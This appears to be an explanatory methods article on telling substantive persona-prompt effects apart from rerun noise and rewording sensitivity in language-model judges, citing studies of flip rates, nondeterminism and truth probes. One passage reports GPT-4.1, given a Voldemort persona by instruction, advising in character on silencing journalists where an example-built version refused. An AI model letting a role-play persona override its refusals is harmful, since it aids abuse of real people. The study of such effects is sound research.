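# Telling Substantive Persona Effects Apart from Noise in Language Model Judgments

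## What counts as a persona effect, and what can imitate one?

A persona prompt is text that gives a large language model a role or identity, or tells it who it is dealing with. Examples are "You are a consumer-rights lawyer" and "The user is a 27-year-old woman". Researchers and companies add persona prompts when they ask a model to judge something, such as whether an answer is correct or whether a complaint deserves a refund. The model's verdict is the label, score or choice it returns, and an item is each thing it judges.

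A model's verdicts can change after someone adds a persona, such as a lawyer or a 27-year-old, even if the persona's identity has no effect. Models often return different verdicts when someone runs the same prompt again or rewords it without changing its meaning. Adding a persona involves both a new run and new words, so either could produce the change.

### How a model produces a verdict

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, set out the conversion. If *z* is a token's score, *s* the prompt and *T* a setting called temperature, then

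$$p(t \mid s) = \frac{\exp(z_t/T)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(z_{t'}/T)}$$

The software then usually samples one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and at temperature 0 the software always takes that token. Even then, a hosted model's output can vary between runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) suggests causes such as request batching and floating-point rounding.

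Suppose "yes" and "no" are the only plausible answers to a question, and "yes" scores 0.4 higher. At temperature 1, the probability of "yes" is 0.60, and two runs of the same prompt disagree 48% of the time. At temperature 0, every run should give "yes". Now add a sentence that lowers the score of "yes" by 0.6 relative to "no". The probability of "yes" drops to 0.45, and the temperature-0 verdict switches to "no". On an easier question, where "yes" leads by 4, the same sentence lowers the probability only from 0.98 to 0.97, and the verdict does not change. Small changes of text or layout can therefore flip a label near a decision boundary, as Camuffo and colleagues point out. The flip looks the same whether the sentence's meaning or its incidental phrasing caused it.

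A single verdict also leaves out most of what the model computed. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) recovers more of it by adding up the probabilities of all tokens that express "yes" and dividing by the total for "yes" and "no" together. For judges that choose among several options, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that a probability-weighted average of all options was more accurate than the most probable option in 92 of 120 cases. With these probabilities, a researcher could see a persona shift the odds on an item even if the verdict stayed the same.

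That access is often missing or misleading. Many judges write out their reasoning first, and Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that three small Qwen3 models did not begin with a verdict on 12% to 49% of answer pairs. When the reasoning comes first, according to *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), the verdict token only repeats a choice the model has already made in prose. Commercial providers have also removed controls. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, the model ignores any temperature setting, and a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, includes the error message returned when a user requests token probabilities from a reasoning model. Anyone studying such a model has to run the same prompt repeatedly and count the verdicts.

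### Three places a persona can enter

A persona may be a role given to the judge itself. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) asked seven models the same questions under each of 162 personas, from "dentist" to "gay person", using prompts that began "You are a". Developers of automated judges do the same when they tell a model to grade as a strict examiner.

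The persona may instead be a respondent whom the model simulates because the user wants to know what somebody else would say. Market research firms already sell such answers. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, simulated 14,000 respondents, each based on the recorded attributes of one real participant in the European Social Survey, and compared the model's answers with that participant's own.

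The persona may also describe the author of the text or the user asking the question, while the model keeps its ordinary role. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, conveyed a user's age, gender or ethnicity through names, explicit statements and earlier conversations, then asked the model for medical, legal and other advice.

How much a persona should change a model's judgments depends on how the persona is used. A model playing a strict examiner should grade differently from one playing a lenient examiner. Simulated pensioners should differ from simulated students about as much as real pensioners differ from real students. But a user's gender should not change the answers to the medical questions that Weeber and colleagues used, because doctors had checked that the right answers did not depend on it.

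Findings about one persona effect do not carry over to another either. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked models to comment on political events, varying both the user's political identity and the model's political role. The assigned role mainly moved the model's starting position and had limited effect on how far the model then shifted in response to the user's identity or stated opinion.

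### Rerunning, rewording and the persona itself

In a hypothetical example, a model labels each of 1,000 customer complaints "refund" or "no refund". An analyst runs a plain prompt on all of them, then adds "You are a consumer-rights lawyer" and runs them again. The flip rate is the share of items on which two conditions give different verdicts. Here the verdicts differ on 120 complaints, so the flip rate is 12%.

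The analyst then runs the plain prompt again, unchanged, and 50 verdicts differ from the first run, which is 5% repeat noise. Next the analyst changes "Decide whether the customer should get a refund" to "Should the customer get a refund? Decide", and 100 verdicts differ. That 10% includes repeat noise because the reworded prompt also required a new run. Wording sensitivity is the variation that rewording adds beyond repeat noise.

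The persona run also used a fresh sample from the model and an extra sentence in the prompt, so the 12% flip rate alone is weak evidence of a persona effect. A rewording that didn't mention a lawyer flipped 10% of verdicts. Subtracting 10 from 12 doesn't give a persona effect of 2% either, because flips overlap and cancel. The lawyer persona may move a verdict towards a refund, and chance may move it back in the same run.

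A persona effect is the change due to who the persona is, so it should recur when the same persona is described in different words. To test a lawyer persona, the analyst could try "You represent consumers in disputes with retailers" and "Act as an attorney for customers". If each version changes the decision on about 120 complaints, but a different 120 each time, the wording is the more likely cause. If the same 80 complaints turn into refunds under every version, and the decisions on them stay the same when the analyst rewords the plain prompt, the persona is a much more likely cause.

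Psychologists have long distinguished the two kinds of instability. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) separates test–retest reliability, which is how stable scores are across repeats of the same test, from parallel-forms reliability, which is how stable they are across equivalent versions of it. High reliability of one kind does not guarantee the other. In *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), persona-prompted judges largely repeated their preferences about thirteen hours later, but paraphrasing one persona's description raised the share of its judgments that depended on which answer came first from 49.4% to 73.4%.

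Published flip rates need careful reading because papers define them differently. Yagubyan counts the share of repeated runs whose verdict on an item differs from the majority verdict. If that share is 14% and there are two possible verdicts, two runs picked at random disagree about 24% of the time.

### Standard errors, intervals and p-values

The company's 1,000 complaints are a sample, and another 1,000 would give a slightly different flip rate. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* independent items, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 1 percentage point for a flip rate of 12% on 1,000 complaints.

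A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors on either side of the estimate, in this case from 10.0% to 14.0%. If the analyst drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. With only 100 complaints, the interval would run from 5.6% to 18.4%. The rewording figure of 10% is well inside that range, and the rerun figure of 5% is just below it.

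A null hypothesis is the assumption that a test is designed to refute, usually that some difference is zero. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. It is often misread as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. If the flip rates are treated as independent, the gap between the persona (12%) and rerunning (5%) has a p-value far below 0.001, so the persona clearly flipped more verdicts than rerunning did. The gap between the persona and rewording (10%) has a p-value of about 0.15, so it is unclear whether the persona flipped more than rewording did. A test that matched the conditions complaint by complaint might give a clearer answer.

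How much a small p-value tells us depends on the hypothesis it counts against. Luz de Araujo and Roth tested the null hypothesis that all personas produce the same pattern of right and wrong answers, and rejected it for every model and dataset, with p-values below 0.001. But that hypothesis could be false just because models are sensitive to wording. They therefore also ran "helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it, and the scores varied less among these prompts than among the personas. This comparison, rather than the p-values, bears on whether the personas matter.

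Lin warns against treating 1,000 completions from one model as 1,000 independent participants, because this makes confidence intervals artificially narrow. Running a prompt 1,000 times on a single complaint measures precisely how the model handles that complaint, but not how it handles others.

### What depends on the distinction

Some users assemble a panel by giving one model several personas and counting the votes. If the personas differ only by repeat noise, this amounts to asking one judge several times, which makes the average steadier but doesn't add a second opinion. Even panels of different models provide far fewer independent votes than they have judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families and found that their errors coincided so often that the nine carried the information of about 2.2 independent votes. The effective number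 of votes is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product data, that correlation was 0.34 between judges from different model families and 0.53 within a family. At 0.53, nine judges would be worth 1.7 votes. Personas of a single model share even more than models in the same family do, so the burden of proof is on anyone who treats them as independent judges.

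A persona can also determine too much of a simulated respondent's answers. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), two simulated citizens of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of options 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two human respondents from the same group. Suchecki and Florès found that the persona accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in the matched humans' answers. These persona effects are real, but they misrepresent the people described.

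Developers who assign a role to an automated judge need to know whether the role has any effect and whether that effect is the one they intended. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that six adversarial personas changed the accuracy of one judge, Qwen3-14B, by only 0.08%, while an instruction to be lenient lowered LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy by about 10 points because the model began accepting wrong answers. An instruction to be strict lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by 12 points when the model had room to reason at length, because it rejected correct answers. For judges of search results, *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) found that most models' labels stayed close to those from the standard prompt, and that personas did not uniformly bring the labels closer to human judgments.

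A bias audit that confuses persona effects with noise may report a bias that doesn't exist or miss one that does. Weeber and colleagues describe a health question to which Gemma-3-27B answered "yes" when the prompt gave no information about the user. When a name conveyed the user's gender, only the male persona still received a "yes". When the prompt stated "The user is" followed by the gender, only the non-binary persona did, and when earlier conversations supplied the cue, all three did. An auditor who tested only names would have reported a bias in favour of men, while one who tested only conversations would have reported none. Guerra-Solano and Li (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, varied persona wording, task wording and temperature for 41 personas on small open models, and found that the best and worst personas changed with the settings. They conclude that performance differences between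 personas are not, on their own, reliable evidence that a model is biased in a specific way.

### A working criterion

A persona effect counts as substantive here if it changes the verdict, recurs across wordings of the same persona, and exceeds two baselines by more than sampling error can readily explain. The baselines are the changes that come from rerunning the prompt and from harmlessly rewording it. The effect of the consumer-rights lawyer persona exceeds the rerunning baseline but has not yet been shown to exceed the rewording baseline. Its recurrence is untested because the analyst has so far run only one description of the lawyer. An effect that fails these tests is undetermined, since it may be real but too small to detect with 1,000 complaints.

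Whether a persona changes a model's verdict is a separate question from how much it changes the response. A model told to act as a lawyer may write very differently, citing statutes and adopting a sterner tone, and still refund exactly the same complaints.

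## When a persona changes the answer, has it changed the conclusion?

In the refund example, the lawyer persona and the plain prompt gave different results on 120 of 1,000 complaints. Before calling these changed decisions, the analyst should read them. A persona can change what a model returns in five ways:

- The style changes but the verdict does not.
- The format breaks. The model argues for a refund at length and never writes the word that the software looks for.
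- The model refuses, for instance on the ground that it cannot give legal advice.
- The score shifts without crossing a threshold. "Refund" becomes less probable but remains the more probable answer.
- The verdict reverses.

Only a reversal changes what the customer gets. But software that stores everything except "refund" as "no refund" will also count some broken formats and refusals as reversals. If 30 of the 120 differences were miscounted this way, the persona reversed only 90 decisions. Because all 30 would be stored as "no refund", the lawyer persona would also look harsher towards customers than it was.

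### Voice and refusals

A model can adopt a persona's voice without changing its decisions. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) scored how fully a model speaks as a persona separately from how far its answers drift towards harm. When a short seed prompt gave GPT-4o a persona called Spiral, the model scored 0.81 out of 1 for adoption, but it still refused all 40 harmful requests and scored 96 out of 100 on a test of aligned answers. However, the drift measure mostly detects harm. A Marie Curie persona also scored near zero on it, but could still have graded essays differently from the model without a persona.

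Style and judgment may be hard to separate. The mathematical model in *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) lets a persona influence reasoning only through style, but the paper calls this an interpretive assumption and accepts that the two are entangled in practice. When a model judge writes its reasons before its verdict, a change of tone becomes part of the text it uses to compute the verdict.

Whether a model refuses can depend on how a persona is set up, even when the persona's name stays the same. Berczi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a Lord Voldemort persona through either biographical examples or a direct instruction, and it claimed to be Voldemort in both cases. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version built from examples refused, while the instructed version gave advice in character. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that refusal rates differ even between synonymous personas.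 Refusals should therefore be recorded as a separate category. Counting them as "no" treats unwillingness to answer as a judgment, and dropping them means that the two conditions no longer cover the same items.

### Lost answers or lost knowledge?

Doudkin (2025), in *LLMs on Drugs*, gave GPT-5-mini 100 multiple-choice science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark under each of five prompts. Four prompts told the model in a sentence that it was on LSD, cocaine, alcohol or cannabis, and the fifth was a sober control. Every prompt required a line with "Answer" and a letter. Doudkin set the temperature to 0, capped outputs at 300 tokens and counted an output without a letter as wrong. The last column below excludes those outputs.

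| Condition | Correct out of 100 | No letter | Correct among outputs with a letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | 45 | 21 | 57% (45 of 79) |
| LSD | 19 | 53 | 40% (19 of 47) |
| Cocaine | 21 | 55 | 47% (21 of 45) |
| Alcohol | 10 | 60 | 25% (10 of 40) |
| Cannabis | 30 | 38 | 48% (30 of 62) |

Doudkin's p-values for the drop in accuracy run from 0.041 for cannabis to 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ for alcohol. They are good evidence that the scored accuracy fell, but not that the model knew less science. If the alcohol persona had only made the model omit answer letters more often, and accuracy on the remaining answers had stayed at the sober 57%, it would have scored about 23%. It scored 10%, so by this estimate missing letters explain 22 of the 35 points lost. Across the four personas, the same calculation attributes 63% to 81% of the loss to missing letters. Among outputs with a letter, a rough test finds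 a clear difference in accuracy from the control only for alcohol (p ≈ 0.001). The p-value is about 0.07 for LSD and about 0.3 for the other two.

Even the alcohol result does not show that the model lost knowledge, because the 40 questions that received a letter may have been unusually hard. If all 60 missing answers had been right, the alcohol persona would have scored 70, and the sober prompt would have scored 66 if its missing answers had also been right. Doudkin reports that the reasoning often began correctly and stopped before naming an option. The token cap may have contributed. Answers were longest under cannabis, where the median was only 268 characters, well short of 300 tokens, but GPT-5-mini also generates hidden reasoning that may have used up the limit. A higher cap, or a follow-up request for the letter alone, would help settle the question.

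Ordinary professional roles also make models worse at following format instructions. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, took tasks from real conversations in which users had assigned the model a role, and ran each task with and without the role. A program checked explicit constraints such as word counts, forbidden words and a fixed closing phrase. The role lowered strict compliance in all eight models, by 17 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 30 in Llama 3.3 70B. After adjustment for answer length, the odds of compliance were still about one-eighth as high with a persona as without one. Compliance fell more for constraints on the content of the response than for constraints on its outer structure, which is mildly reassuring for anyone using a judge that returns its verdict in a fixed outer format.

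### Probabilities, scores and labels

Even a cleanly formatted label doesn't show how close the decision was. Suppose the lawyer persona lowers the probability of "refund" from 0.52 to 0.48 on a borderline complaint, and from 0.95 to 0.60 on a clear-cut one. At temperature 0, only the borderline label flips, even though the probability shift on the clear-cut complaint is almost nine times as large. The shift is about 16 times as large in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which at temperature 1 equal the gap between the two token scores. The log-odds fall from 2.94 to 0.41 on the clear-cut complaint and from 0.08 to −0.08 on the borderline one.

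Sampling at temperature 1 gives the opposite impression. On the borderline complaint, two runs of the plain prompt disagree 49.9% of the time, and a plain run and a persona run disagree 50.1% of the time, so the persona's effect barely shows. On the clear-cut complaint, disagreement rises from 9.5% between two plain runs to 41% between a plain run and a persona run.

Labels are the right thing to analyse when somebody acts on them, as the company does when it pays a refund. Probabilities are better for detecting whether a persona has any influence at all, especially with few items. The share of repeated runs that return "refund" is a coarse substitute for the probability. With 20 runs and a true probability of 0.5, its standard error is 0.11. The gap between 0.52 and 0.48 would reach two standard errors only after about 1,250 runs of each prompt. Scores on a scale suit questions of degree,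 such as how severely an examiner marks, though a study of examiners should also report how many candidates cross the pass mark.

Graded measures can also detect effects too small to matter. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, gave a small Llama model 14,024 multiple-choice questions and changed only the adjective in personas such as "good student". Negative adjectives lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 0.0027 relative to positive ones (p < 0.001). If the model sampled its answers, it would answer about 38 fewer of the 14,024 questions correctly. The effect on individual questions can be larger than the average, and Poonia and Jain found questions that the model answered correctly under one persona but not another.

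Some reported differences in labels are much larger. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026), a model labelled items under 1,500 personas, and its agreement with human labels ranged from 0.416 to 0.792 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each category equal weight. For the gap to be that wide, the best and worst personas must have produced different labels for many items. However, chance alone would create some gap between the best and worst of 1,500 personas.

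### More blame, or blame for someone else?

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, asked four models to rate who was more at fault in 131 personal disputes from a Reddit forum, on a scale from 1 (poster strongly at fault) to 5 (others strongly at fault). Human annotators had split evenly on every dispute, for an average of 3. Each of the 500 personas combined an age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality, and the researchers instructed the model to let every one of these shape its judgment.

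Without a persona, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA-4-Maverick leaned towards blaming the author, averaging 2.86, 2.63 and 2.61 on a scale with a midpoint of 3. With personas, the average for every group was still below 3. Authoritarian-right personas blamed the author most and libertarian-left personas least. Personas thus changed the degree of blame more than its direction. The fourth model, Qwen3-235B, more often blamed the other people and averaged 3.15 without a persona.

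Other changes to the prompt did move averages across the midpoint. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the two options, LLaMA-4-Maverick's average rose from 2.71 to 3.05, crossing the midpoint as none of its persona groups had. GPT-4o's average stayed below it, moving from 2.72 to 2.59. Telling the models to imagine being the narrator of the dispute raised GPT-4o's average to 3.30 and LLaMA-4-Maverick's to 3.83. A role with a personal stake in the outcome therefore changed the direction of blame, which ideology and personality had not done on average.

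Group averages can hide reversals on single disputes. GPT-4o's scores averaged 2.72 plus or minus 1.19, and a spread that wide requires some scores of 4 or 5. Liu and colleagues also staged debates between personas that had initially disagreed about the same dispute, drawing ten such pairs for each dispute. Some of those disagreements may be random variation between repeated runs, so it is unclear how many verdicts the personas themselves reversed.

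### Does a role-played answer reflect what the model represents as true?

A model playing Charles Darwin may answer that light travels through a luminiferous aether. It may be reporting what Darwin would have said, or the persona may have changed how the model represents the facts. A researcher simulating a Victorian needs only the report, but someone who adds an expert persona in the hope of a better assessment is relying on the persona to do more than make the model imitate an expert.

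Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for the difference in the model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. Their probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to separate 800 true statements from 800 false ones. It gives a new statement a higher score when the statement's activations resemble those of true statements.

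The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B 15 historical personas. For each persona they compared 120 false statements that people of the time believed, such as the claim about the aether, with 120 false statements on matching topics that the persona would have rejected. If Δ is the change in probe score when the persona is introduced, then

$$\text{protection gap} = \Delta_{\text{believed}} - \Delta_{\text{rejected}}$$

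On Llama, a persona instruction produced a gap of +0.86, and it was positive for all 15 personas. But the period beliefs did not move into the range of true statements. The persona lowered their scores, though less than those of the rejected falsehoods, and the two groups stayed close together. Fine-tuning the model on 300 in-character answers had a similar effect, raising period beliefs by only 0.05 on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, which can make a model endorse harmful views far outside medicine, raised falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28.

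The model's behaviour under challenge also suggested that the persona had changed its performance rather than its conclusions. Sturgeon and colleagues supplied a period belief as the model's own statement and then objected that many experts disagreed. The fine-tuned Llama personas defended the belief 14% of the time, compared with 65% for statements true both then and now. They often retracted it while still speaking in character. More intensive character training raised the defence rate for period beliefs to 62% and their probe scores by 0.12, so deeper training may begin to change more than the performance.

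Control texts make the protection gap harder to interpret. In one version of the experiment, 32 biographical questions and answers evoked the persona without naming it. The controls used either mixed biographical facts about the other personas or neutral encyclopaedia-style facts about subjects such as Antarctica. On Llama, the matching biography produced a gap of +0.88. The mixed biographies produced +0.67, about three-quarters as much, and the neutral texts produced +0.33 to +0.36, more than a third as much. On Qwen, only the matching biography produced a positive gap, of +1.18. One neutral text produced −0.16, but the other produced −2.24, a larger shift than the matching biography produced.

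Another weakness of the Llama control figures is that they come from layer 30. Sturgeon and colleagues found that around that depth, the probe did no better than chance at distinguishing true from false statements in chat format. The +0.86 comes from layer 56, where the probe ranked a true statement above a false one 92% of the time. We therefore cannot use the controls to estimate how much of the +0.86 an irrelevant text would have produced.

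A probe can show that a model's activations carry information that separates true statements from false ones, and that a persona moves some scores more than others, but it cannot establish what the model believes. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may be tracking coherence or likelihood, which often accompany truth. A probe also does not show that the model uses this information to reach a verdict. Interventions are better evidence of cause. Poonia and Jain copied activations from a run with one student persona into a run with another, and traced the persona's influence from early layers at the persona's adjective to attention in the middle layers. This explains how the persona affects the answer, but not whether the model represents the answer as true.

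The meaning of a probe's score can also change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a factuality probe on Gemma 3 27B and made it robust to a game in which the user asks for the opposite of every real answer. They then replayed a conversation about a model's consciousness. Scores for questions on that topic inverted, so answers previously scored as false were now scored as factual, while scores for basic science stayed roughly the same. When a script had two models argue opposite sides, the scores switched back and forth with the speaker. The scores changed much less during explicitly fictional stories. Lampinen and colleagues attribute the changes to role-play rather than a change in the model's knowledge, but someone who saw only the scores could have concluded that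 the model's judgment had changed.

Asking the model to step out of character is an easier check, but the wording of the request matters here too. Berczi and colleagues asked a fine-tuned persona one such question and measured a score of 0.80 with a leading phrasing and 0.00 with an open one.

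## How much do verdicts change when nothing relevant has changed?

In the refund example, 50 of 1,000 decisions changed when the analyst ran the plain prompt again. To see where such a figure comes from, suppose that the model returns "refund" on a complaint with probability *p*, and that each run is an independent draw. The first run returns "refund" and the second "no refund" with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and the opposite order has the same probability. The chance that two runs disagree is therefore

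$$d = 2p(1-p)$$

If a model gives one of two verdicts with probability *p* = 0.9, a pair of runs will disagree 18% of the time. The disagreement rate peaks at 50% when *p* is 0.5 and drops to 2% when *p* is 0.99.

Repeat noise over a set of items is the average of these rates, and very different sets can have the same average. The analyst's 5% could mean that *p* is about 0.974 on every complaint, or that the model always gives the same answer on 900 complaints and is equally likely to give either answer on the other 100. Two runs can't distinguish these cases, but ten could, because in the second case the verdicts would keep changing on the same 100 complaints.

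### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical verdicts

Temperature 0 removes the random draw, but on a hosted model the token scores can still change slightly between runs. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the last digits. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the arithmetic. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digits can change which one the model picks. If the model writes out its reasoning before the verdict, everything after that token may differ too.

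Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, tested this explanation by running an open model on a private server, with software designed to make results independent of batch size. The model ranked ten candidate solutions to an arithmetic problem. On a quiet server, 1.3% of well-formed rankings differed between runs of the same request. When the server was also handling eight streams of other requests, 10.8% differed. Load alone can make a model much less repeatable, even with software meant to prevent this. Whether load explains the variation in commercial services is unknown, because customers cannot see how busy the servers are.

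The probability behind a verdict can vary widely even when the verdict stays the same. Camuffo and colleagues sent GPT-4o the same prompt 100 times, asking which of two business models was more likely to succeed. The probability of business model A ranged from 0.68 to 0.92, and the range was just as wide at temperature 0. Temperature-0 labels would not have shown this variation, because the probability of A was always above one half.

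### Replays on the same day and on later days

Zhu and Zhang also measured repeat noise on a commercial service. They sent 100 ranking requests to a hosted Qwen model, waited at least 24 hours, and sent byte-identical requests again. Only 78 of the 100 rankings matched exactly, short of the 99 they had required in advance. None of the information the provider returned alongside the answers had changed.

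That 22% counts any change in a ranking of ten solutions, so it is not comparable to a 22% flip rate on refunds. Each ranking implies 45 pairwise comparisons, and reversing just one makes the ranking different. In half of the 22 changed rankings, the only difference was that two adjacent solutions had swapped places. The top-ranked solution was the same in 95 of the 100 replays, and 98.6% of the pairwise comparisons were unchanged. Repeat noise in the same data would therefore have been 5% for a study that used only the judge's first choice.

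Verdicts may differ between days because the provider changed the model overnight. Comparing same-day and cross-day agreement can test this. If the probability of "refund" is *p* on Monday and *q* on Tuesday, a Monday run and a Tuesday run disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). This exceeds the average disagreement between two runs on the same day by exactly (*p* − *q*)². So if the model drifts between days, agreement should be lower across days than within them.

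Zhu and Zhang replayed their 100 requests five times on each of two days. The median share of identical rankings was 80.5% for two replays on the same day and 80.0% for replays on different days. A second round over five other days gave 81.5% and 81.0%. The original mismatch was therefore about as large as they would have found by repeating the requests on the same day. Stability varied a little from day to day. On the worst day of the second round, the same-day figure fell to 78%, and nothing in the recorded information distinguished that day in advance.

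Other providers' models also gave different rankings when rerun. The same-day medians were 74% for a Mistral model, 77.5% for Qwen, 85% for GPT-4.1 and 88% for a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's rankings varied even though its software build identifier showed no change throughout.

These comparisons could miss a small drift because the excess disagreement grows with the square of the shift. For a yes/no verdict, a shift of 7 percentage points in the probability of a yes lowers cross-day agreement by only half a percentage point. The comparisons also cover days rather than months, and used model versions with fixed dates in their names. Providers sometimes switch an undated name to a newer model. If a researcher runs the control in March and the persona in June under an undated name, the difference may come from a change of model.

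### Repeat noise in simulated survey answers

Repeat noise also varies between questions put to the same model. Suchecki and Florès gave GPT-5-mini 1,000 personas and asked each of them 15 survey questions three times, in separate calls. The service did not allow them to change the temperature from its default of 1. They then split the variance of the answers to each question into a part between personas and a part between repeated runs of the same persona:

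$$\text{run-to-run share} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The run-to-run share of the variance averaged 17.5%. It was lowest, at 5.3%, for a question about personal responsibility to reduce climate change, and highest, at 35.5%, for one about interest in politics. The rest of the variance lies between personas, and its proportion of the total is the intraclass correlation.

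The answers about politics were also the most likely to be identical, with two runs of a persona matching exactly 92.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% for climate responsibility. GPT-5-mini described 88.6% of the personas in the main study as "Quite interested" in politics. Because the personas differed so little, a few changed answers make up a large share of the variance. Answers about climate responsibility, given on a scale from 0 to 10, often changed between runs, but they also differed widely between personas.

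Which question looks noisiest depends on the measure. Interest in politics has the largest run-to-run share of variance. The question of whether immigrants make the country a better place has the lowest exact agreement, with two runs matching only 48% of the time. Loyalty towards leaders has the most run-to-run variance in absolute terms, almost six times as much as interest in politics. The share is the most useful measure for judging whether personas differ reliably, and exact agreement is the most useful for counting changed answers.

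Rerunning a persona is also not a substitute for asking different people. Suchecki and Florès found that the variance between runs was only 12% of the variation among real respondents that the persona attributes could not predict.

### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Quadrupling the number of runs halves the standard error of the share that return "refund". If a researcher records only the majority verdict instead, the benefit of more runs depends on how close the decision is. The table gives the chance that two independent majority verdicts disagree.

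| Probability of "refund" | Single runs | Majority of 5 runs | Majority of 25 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18% | 1.7% | below 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 48% | 43% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Five runs nearly eliminate repeat noise on the 0.9 complaint but hardly affect the 0.6 one, and no number of runs settles a tie.

Zhu and Zhang encountered both situations. For the ranking of ten solutions, they simulated combining several runs into one ranking, and estimated that two such combined rankings would match 94% of the time with three runs each and 98% with five. In an earlier experiment, a model estimated the probability that each of four solutions was correct. The estimates changed by a median of only 0.7 percentage points between repeats, but the rankings based on them had a median correlation of only 0.40. In about 84% of the tasks, all four solutions were right or all four were wrong, so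 there was little to rank. The smallest gap between two solutions was typically about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Simulating 500 samples for every estimate, or 748,000 calls in total, raised the median correlation only to 0.57.

Averaging also doesn't remove effects that are the same in every run. With more runs, the share of "refund" verdicts approaches the model's probability of giving that verdict for one wording of the prompt. Another wording may have a different probability, and more runs of the original wording won't reveal it.

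### What happens when only the wording changes?

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer an account of why prompts with the same meaning produce different probabilities. They treat the model as a mathematical function of its internal representation of the prompt. For a small change in the representation, the change in the log-probability of an answer has an approximate upper limit:

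$$|\Delta \log \pi| \le \lVert \nabla_h \log \pi \rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta h \rVert$$

Here π is the probability of the answer, Δ*h* is the distance between the two prompts' representations, and the gradient ∇ measures how strongly the log-probability responds to changes in the representation. If a model brought paraphrases together as it processed them, Δ*h* would shrink towards zero and the probabilities would have to converge. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance instead grew from layer to layer. A high upper limit doesn't prove that the probabilities differ, but sensitivity to paraphrasing did fall when the researchers forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer. All the models in these tests were small, and many were old.

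The best evidence on how much verdicts change comes from *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of model judges. It tested 25 judges from eight developers on 880 items that people had already labelled. The judges decided whether a statement was correct on 250 items, rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5 on another 250, chose the passage more relevant to a query on a further 250, and chose the better of two responses on the last 130.

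The researchers gave each judge every item under two differently worded instructions meant to be equivalent. For factuality, one instruction begins "Is this statement factually correct?" and the other begins "Is the following statement accurate?" Both call for a YES or NO answer, and the statement being judged stayed the same. The researchers ran each instruction twice, so each judge gave four verdicts per item. They set the temperature to 0 for every judge except one that did not accept the setting.

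From these verdicts they computed how often a judge agreed with itself across the two wordings, and how often it agreed with itself when the wording was the same. Their main measure is the difference:

$$\Delta = \text{agreement across wordings} - \text{agreement on identical prompts}$$

For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same factuality verdict on 95.6% of items across wordings and on 100% when the same prompt was rerun, so Δ is −0.044. A negative Δ means rewording changed more verdicts than rerunning did. Δ does not measure whether the verdicts were right, so a judge that makes the same mistake under both wordings counts as stable.

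| Task | Average Δ | Does the loss exceed 0.02? |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | −0.181 | Yes |
| Factuality | −0.057 | Yes |
| Preference | −0.045 | Not established |
| Relevance | −0.034 | Not established |

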